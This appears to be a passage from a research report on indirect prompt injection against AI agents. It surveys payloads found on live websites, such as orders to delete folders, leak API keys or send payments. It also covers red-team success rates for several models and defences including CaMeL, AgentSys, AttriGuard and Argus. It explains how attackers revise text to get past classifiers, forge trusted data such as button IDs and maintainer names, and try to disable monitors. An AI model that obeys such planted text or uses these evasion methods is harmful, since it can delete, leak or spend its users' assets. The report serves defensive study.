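In April 2026, the same week Google's results appeared, the security company Forcepoint published a smaller collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. One is an instruction to delete what looks like a backup folder, and another is a request for an API key. Others are much milder. One is a hidden notice claiming that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, with a request for a poem about corn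 instead. Another is an instruction to credit the author in any summary and use the word "cows" often.

The evidence is thin for Sewani's argument that these cases show attackers already using injection as a weapon, and that shared wording across sites suggests organised tools. The wording could also match because people copied a joke, and Sewani gives no evidence that any of the ten instructions worked. The page that asks for an API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

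The surveys looked in different places and chose their cases differently.

| Survey | Where it looked | How it found cases | Destructive payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one monthly web archive, plus two search engines | 3,963 phrases, then manual checks | 1.0% of injections carried commands |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Its own detections | 14.2% |
| Google | Several monthly web archives | Common phrases, an AI classifier, then manual checks | "A number of websites" |
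| Sewani | Live websites | Four phrases, then analysis of ten cases | One of ten |

A security company's telemetry probably contains more suspicious pages than a general archive. Visible text was the most common method of placing injections in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas 87% of the injections in the Common Crawl study were hidden from human readers.

Sewani's four search phrases cover orders to ignore previous instructions and text addressed to a large language model. A search for them will find blunt orders and jokes but miss a request that looks like ordinary business correspondence. The surveys may therefore be worst at finding the most carefully written attacks.

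Each payload's share also depends on whether researchers count injections or hosts. In the Common Crawl study, disruption accounts for 58% of the injections but appears on 91% of the hosts. Data theft accounts for 0.08% of the injections and appears on 0.5% of the hosts.

Unit 42 doesn't give its sample size. The three shares it published would roughly fit six, three and two cases out of 21, but they would also fit much larger samples. If the sample was that small, a couple of extra pranks could have changed the ranking.

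Unit 42 also grades severity by the attacker's apparent intent, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. The 14.2% therefore reflects how often attackers requested destruction and can't be used to estimate how much data agents have destroyed.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

Tests of agents usually use stronger attacks than the attacks found on ordinary web pages. Specialists write the injected text and may revise it after each failure, a practice called red-teaming. AI companies publish some of the results in system cards, which are documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

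Anthropic's models have done much better in recent tests than they did a year ago. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists no successful attacks against the browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

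The browser result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 trials about 5% of the time. The scenarios were also chosen for testing, and a real attacker may think of something they don't cover. The browser result is consistent with the August test, in a different setting, where none of 720 attempts against Anthropic's coding agent succeeded.

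The figures for Opus 5 may understate how well the best current models resist injection, because Anthropic has since released newer ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 review, notes better resistance to indirect injection in Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to both models in November.

Older results show how much repeated attempts and the type of agent can matter.

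| Model and date | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
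| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Gray Swan test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports rates as high as 92% for competing models at the time. The benchmark may have used different attacks from the later Gray Swan test, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% may not be entirely due to better models. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable.

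A simple calculation helps explain the effect of repeated attempts. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rates would be

after 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%

after 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts can't all have been alike. Suppose instead that only a share s of the test scenarios are vulnerable, and that each attempt on those has a chance p of success. After k attempts, the overall rate is

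s × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

Setting s = 63% and p = 7.5% gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, very close to all three measurements. Other explanations could fit three numbers equally well. But if this one is roughly right, an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average for a vulnerable kind of task and might never succeed with a resistant kind.

An average success rate is hard to apply to a particular product because the same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but was much weaker when it operated a graphical interface. Safeguards helped there, but attackers still succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt. A company that tested only the coding agent would have badly underestimated the risk of using the model with a graphical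 interface.

Comparing companies is harder because they publish different tests. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, including results after repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark but didn't report results for repeated attempts either. A high published attack success rate may therefore reflect a weaker model, a harder test or a more open company.

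These rates also cannot be combined with the web surveys to estimate how many agents attackers hijack. The tests use strong attacks on selected tasks, whereas most planted texts are crude. Success in a red-teaming test depends on the tools the tested agent has, and a real agent that reads the same text may not have them.

### Confirmed losses to criminals

None of the four surveys identifies a victim. Researchers can find a planted instruction on a page, but they can't tell from the page whether an agent has obeyed it. To confirm a theft by indirect injection, an investigator would need to link the attacker's text to the agent's action and the victim's loss.

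Two of Unit 42's cases clearly involve fraud. One is the scam advertisement for "military glasses", which contained an instruction meant to make AI reviewers approve it. The other is a phishing site that impersonated a betting company and contained an instruction for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Unit 42 doesn't report that either instruction worked.

The pages that ask for payments are harder to judge. Two of the sites on Unit 42's list told an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. One of these sites is also among Sewani's ten cases, so the reports are not independent evidence. Another page told an agent to buy running shoes and warned that it would fail a test if it didn't, which suggests the author may have been experimenting. A site offering 3D models asked for a donation, and an AI service's website tried to make agents sign their users up for a paid plan.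 The last two look more like aggressive marketing than organised crime, though a user who paid without agreeing would still lose money. None of the reports documents a payment.

Attackers have also done more than plant text on websites. Someone placed a file in a customer's Downloads folder that led to real malware, but Forever Security's software blocked the installation. The attacker in the Amazon Q incident got a deletion prompt into a public release, but the prompt did no known damage. Both were real attempts, unlike EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the other data thefts that researchers staged to demonstrate a flaw.

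The Freysa and AIXBT losses described earlier are not good evidence that criminals can steal money by planting instructions for someone else's agent to find. Freysa was a public contest, and injection may not have caused the AIXBT loss.

Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. A bank would probably record an agent's unwanted purchase as ordinary card fraud, and a company that finds its data for sale may never learn that an assistant leaked it. Companies also have little reason to publicise such a loss. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against frequent, large thefts than against occasional small ones.

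Criminals may also have had little need for prompt injection because conventional methods already work, as the hackerbot-claw attacks showed. According to Google, attackers used to find injection difficult, and even a hijacked model often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects more attempts, and more sophisticated ones, because agents are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers can use their own agents to reduce the cost of an attack.

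## What limits the harm once an injected instruction has been followed?

An agent that follows an injected instruction can do only what the surrounding software allows. Developers can narrow its permissions, isolate it from the rest of the computer, keep outside text away from the model that plans the work, track where data came from, or require a person to approve risky actions. Training and filters instead make the model less likely to obey the injected instruction.

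### Why training and filters can't guarantee safety

Developers train models to ignore instructions in fetched material, mark outside text with tags or encodings, and use classifiers to block injected text. All three methods reduce the chance that the model follows text it has read, which is one part of the earlier formula for the chance of harm.

Training seems to work well against familiar attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.2% of 935 standard instruction injections succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence. Marking has done much worse. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success on the older GPT-4o mini rose slightly with a well-known marking method, from 30.7% to 35.2%. Kashyap and colleagues found that tags made no difference with GPT-5.1.

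Results on familiar attacks are a poor predictor of how well a defence works when an attacker can revise the text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 test cases. These are the results with the Llama 3.3 model.

| Defence | Success of prepared attacks | Success of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0% | 55.7% |
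| PromptArmor, a model that removes injected instructions | 0% | 41.0% |
| Meta SecAlign, a training method | 1.6% | 24.6% |

These defences depend on recognising an injection from its text, which is difficult because there are endless ways to write one. One injection that got past PromptArmor presented stealing a company's chat messages as a routine audit step after hiring someone. The automated attacker could see how each defence reacted, which a real attacker usually can't, so the revised rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of real attacks.

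Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is a continuing problem. Google retrains its models and classifiers on new attacks. It also uses deterministic rules on web addresses, confirmations and combinations of tools, which its staff can change faster than they can retrain a model.

### Fewer permissions and isolated machines

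Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job needs. An agent's job changes with every request, so OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task.

The guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a new contract. The agent's permission to make payments doesn't determine which payments are part of its task, so OpenAI recommends a separate approval for new commitments.

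OpenAI also suggests identifying the worst action an agent can complete before a person or another system has to make a decision. In another of its examples, a coding agent finds text in a code repository with instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may try both, but it can only propose changes, and the repository's rules block the unsafe ones. The attack wastes some time but doesn't affect the live product.

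The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on files, network access and processes, so they hold even when injected text persuades the agent to try to break them. If the sandbox contains only a copy of a project, the agent can delete only the copy.

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it, such as a password. It also has little effect on tools that act elsewhere. If an agent uses a mail service to delete a folder, the deletion happens on the service's own servers, outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure it for each new capability.

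### Separating the planner from the reader

Some agents need both to read strangers' messages and to send private files, so removing either permission would stop them from doing their job. Developers can instead divide the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a reading model with no tools processes outside text. The reading model returns values, such as a date or an address, which ordinary software stores and passes to the next tool.

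CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, combines this separation with data tracking. The planning model writes a short program. The interpreter that runs it records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks a CaMeL-style agent to send a signed contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and written that email. It contains the attacker's address and an instruction for any AI assistant to delete the contracts folder.

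1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the address, opens the contract and sends it.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
3. The reading model extracts the address. It also reads the instruction to delete the folder, but it has no tool for doing so and the program contains no deletion step. The address keeps the outsider label.
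4. The interpreter opens the contract and labels it private.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule that private files may go only to addresses the user typed or saved. The recipient's address came from an outsider, so the interpreter blocks the email and asks the user.

The deletion fails because outside text can't add steps to the program. Sending the contract was already part of the program, so only the label on the address stops it. The same rule would block the supplier's real address, because that would come from an email too. The user therefore has to confirm legitimate requests as well, and this is safer only if the user checks the address.

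Labels can also be lost when outside text influences a decision. Suppose the program pays an invoice only if an email says the goods have arrived. The amount and recipient may come from trusted records, but the email still determines whether the payment happens. CaMeL's strict mode tracks this influence, so it is safer but blocks more ordinary work.

The CaMeL defense makes agents complete fewer tasks and take much longer. In tests by four research groups, agents completed between 58% and 98% of their tasks with no defense and between 30% and 77% with CaMeL. He et al. measured an average of 165 seconds per task with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without it.

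CaMeL stopped every instruction injection in the tests by Wen and colleagues and He and colleagues, which used AgentDojo's simulated tools. In a test by Kashyap and colleagues with real shell commands, 45% of attacks succeeded against it. Part of the reason is that about an eighth of those attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts, but that is too few to explain the whole result. Another likely reason is that CaMeL's interpreter tracks values between tool calls and can't easily follow what happens inside a shell command.

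### Using the Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two is a simpler way to design an agent. It allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things in a session: read untrustworthy text, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally.

Meta gives an example for each pair. A research assistant can read web pages and send requests to any site, but it runs in a browser without the user's logins, so an attacker can steal little through it. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and the assistant can't open web addresses it has written itself. An internal coding agent can change live systems, so its developers filter its inputs by author.

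An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. It might research a problem on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This prevents theft. To prevent deletion as well, the switch must also remove the agent's permission to change files.

Meta warns that following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. An agent can still make mistakes or have excessive privileges, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

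### Three defences from 2026

AgentSys, designed by Wen and colleagues, separates planning from reading but lets the agent change its plan as it works. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the full result and returns only that information. If the worker tries to use a tool that could change something, another model checks the call against the user's request without seeing the outside text. If the checking model rejects the call, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text and tries again.

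AgentSys also limits how long an injection can influence the agent by discarding the worker's context after each tool call. Injected text normally stays in the context window, so an early injection has more chances to work. Without a defense, attacks on tasks with four tool calls succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection was in the first result, but 5.9% when it was in the third.

On AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success with GPT-4o mini from 30.7% to 0.8%. Agents completed slightly more tasks than before but used about four times as many tokens. An automated attacker that revised its text raised the success rate to 2.1%. The main weakness is that a name or address returned by the worker can contain an instruction. The software checks that the reply is valid JSON, a standard data format, but doesn't strictly enforce the list of requested fields.

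AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the outside text had been less commanding. At each step, a model rewrites that text as neutral statements. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send the report. The agent then repeats the step with the rewritten text and the same history of actions. AttriGuard allows the original call only if a matching call appears in the second run. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model checks whether the call fits the user's request.

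The AttriGuard defence stopped all the prepared attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the attacker could revise the attack text, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3, far fewer than with the other defences tested. Tasks took almost three times as long with AttriGuard. The number of tasks completed rose with Gemini and fell with Llama, so the effect on ordinary work is unclear.

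Argus, the November 2026 defence by Kashyap and colleagues, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so an agent can't avoid Argus by writing a script or using a different tool. Argus uses the user's request to determine which files the agent may read, change or delete and which servers it may contact. It pauses attempts to send data over the network, change files outside the working folder or delete files that existed before the session, unless the request or the administrator's settings clearly allow them. In doubtful cases, a separate language model decides.

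Suppose the user asks for a summary of a report, and injected text makes the agent try to delete the report. The request gives permission to read the report but not to delete it, so Argus pauses the deletion and sends it to the separate model for review. If that model rejects the deletion, Argus stops only the program doing the deleting. The agent sees that the command failed and can carry on with the summary.

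To test Argus, the researchers built ORBIT, a set of 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks that use real shell commands. They ran each attack five times per model and counted it as successful if it worked even once, a stricter standard than most tests use.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
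| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

Argus stopped every attack on GPT-5.1 that tried to run unwanted commands, but 80% of the attacks planted in search results still worked. At the operating-system level, stealing data through a search or a web request looks much like ordinary work. Argus also raised false alarms in 12 of the 43 harmless tasks with GLM-5.2. Most of the totals seem to leave out 15 attacks that tried to switch off the monitor. Including them would raise the attack success rate for Opus 4.7 without a defence to 19%.

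Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent. That figure excludes the time a paused action waits for a decision, which can involve a call to another model.

Argus also has a large gap in its protection against deletion, because the agent is allowed to change any file in its working folder. An injected instruction could make the agent overwrite a whole project with blank files. Argus controls which servers the agent contacts but not what commands it sends them. If the user's request names a cloud provider, Argus would probably treat a command to delete a database there like any other connection to that provider.

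### Attacks that use the tools a task needs

Removing unnecessary tools doesn't help when an attack uses a necessary one, as some did in Alhindi's test. Similarly, the few attacks that got past AttriGuard all tried to make the agent visit a particular website, which is reasonable during many tasks. The attacker could remove any commanding language and just mention that more information was available there. An instruction to delete a database would be much harder to fit into an ordinary task, so AttriGuard's success rate depends heavily on what the attacker wants.

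He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets outside text determine what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The email that made Comet delete files from Google Drive was a similar case, so AttriGuard might well have allowed those deletions.

A better response is to restrict how the agent uses each tool. A payment tool can accept only approved recipients, and a file tool can block deletions of more than ten files. Progent, which applies such rules to tool calls, reduced attack success from 30.7% to 7.2% in tests by Wen and colleagues, and agents still completed almost as many tasks. But someone has to write the rules. Models can draft them, though Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed rules automatically with high accuracy.

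### False data without an instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Choi and colleagues call their version agent data injection. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender or the result of an earlier tool call.

Let M be the model's output, I the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, with ∥ joining two pieces of text. In both kinds of attack, A is part of the untrusted data. A successful instruction injection makes the model behave as if A were part of the instructions:

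M(I, T, U ∥ A) ≈ M(I ∥ A, T, U)

A successful data injection makes it behave as if A were part of the trusted data:

M(I, T, U ∥ A) ≈ M(I, T ∥ A, U)

The attacker imitates the punctuation and layout that separate one item from the next. A language model may accept an approximation, whereas a database needs the exact characters. In tests on GPT-5.2 with JSON data, between 36% and 43% of attacks succeeded even though an ordinary program would not have treated the imitation punctuation as real.

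In one demonstration, a user asks a browser agent to summarise a shop's product reviews. One review contains text that looks like the agent's own description of a "Read More" button, but with the ID number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tries to read more reviews, it buys the product. Researchers found this flaw in Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. In another attack, a comment on GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer, so coding agents ran the command it recommended.

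On a modified version of AgentDojo, data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted almost all instruction injections. A classifier detected none of the 108 attacks. Separating the planner from the reader reduced the success rate to 25.0%. Some attacks still succeeded because the reading model could return false values. CaMeL's strict mode reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without a defence.

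A simpler defence is to replace predictable identification numbers with random ones. The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because Atlas uses random numbers. Adding random codes to the names of data fields reduced attack success on the modified AgentDojo to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent included in a total.

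Ordinary lies are even harder to guard against, because a system can correctly record that a price came from a supplier's website without detecting that the price is wrong. The best protection is to compare important facts with an independent record before acting on them.

### Approval by habit

Human approval can stop almost any harmful action, but only if the person pays attention and has the right information. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

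In a test by Anthropic, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The blog Hyrax reports that the testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown. People may therefore pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to dozens of small ones.

A classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made classifier review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. This seems a sensible change, but the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. If a person who catches 13.6% also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, and their mistakes were independent, the share missed would fall only to

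0.11 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 9.5%

A careful person can also approve the wrong thing. In the button attack, Claude in Chrome asked permission to click but didn't say which button. In the GitHub attack, the coding agents had accepted the forged name, so they explained that a maintainer had recommended the command. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the action's actual effect, the system affected and the destination.

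### Which controls help against which payloads

An agent that reads outside text and can affect anything valuable needs several controls, because most controls have no effect on at least one kind of payload. Some defences also make overload slightly worse because they add model calls to every task.

| Control | Theft | Overload | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding private data | Prevents theft of that data | Nothing | Nothing |
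| Address allow-lists | Block direct routes, but not permitted relays | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Read-only access | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents it |
| Sandbox | Protects files outside it | Helps only if it limits memory, processes and time | Protects files outside it |
| Separate planner and reader | Blocks sending that isn't in the plan | Blocks extra tool calls, but not long reasoning | Blocks deletions that aren't in the plan |
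| Data tracking | Stops private data going to untrusted recipients | Nothing | Helps only if a rule covers deletion |
| Kernel enforcement (Argus) | Checks connections to unfamiliar servers | Nothing | Checks deletions, but not overwriting in the working folder |
| Human approval | Helps if the person checks the recipient | Little, because each step looks harmless | Helps if the person checks what will be lost |
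| Spending and step limits | Almost nothing for small secrets | Cap the cost | Nothing if one command is enough |
| Backups the agent can't change | Nothing | Nothing | Allow recovery |
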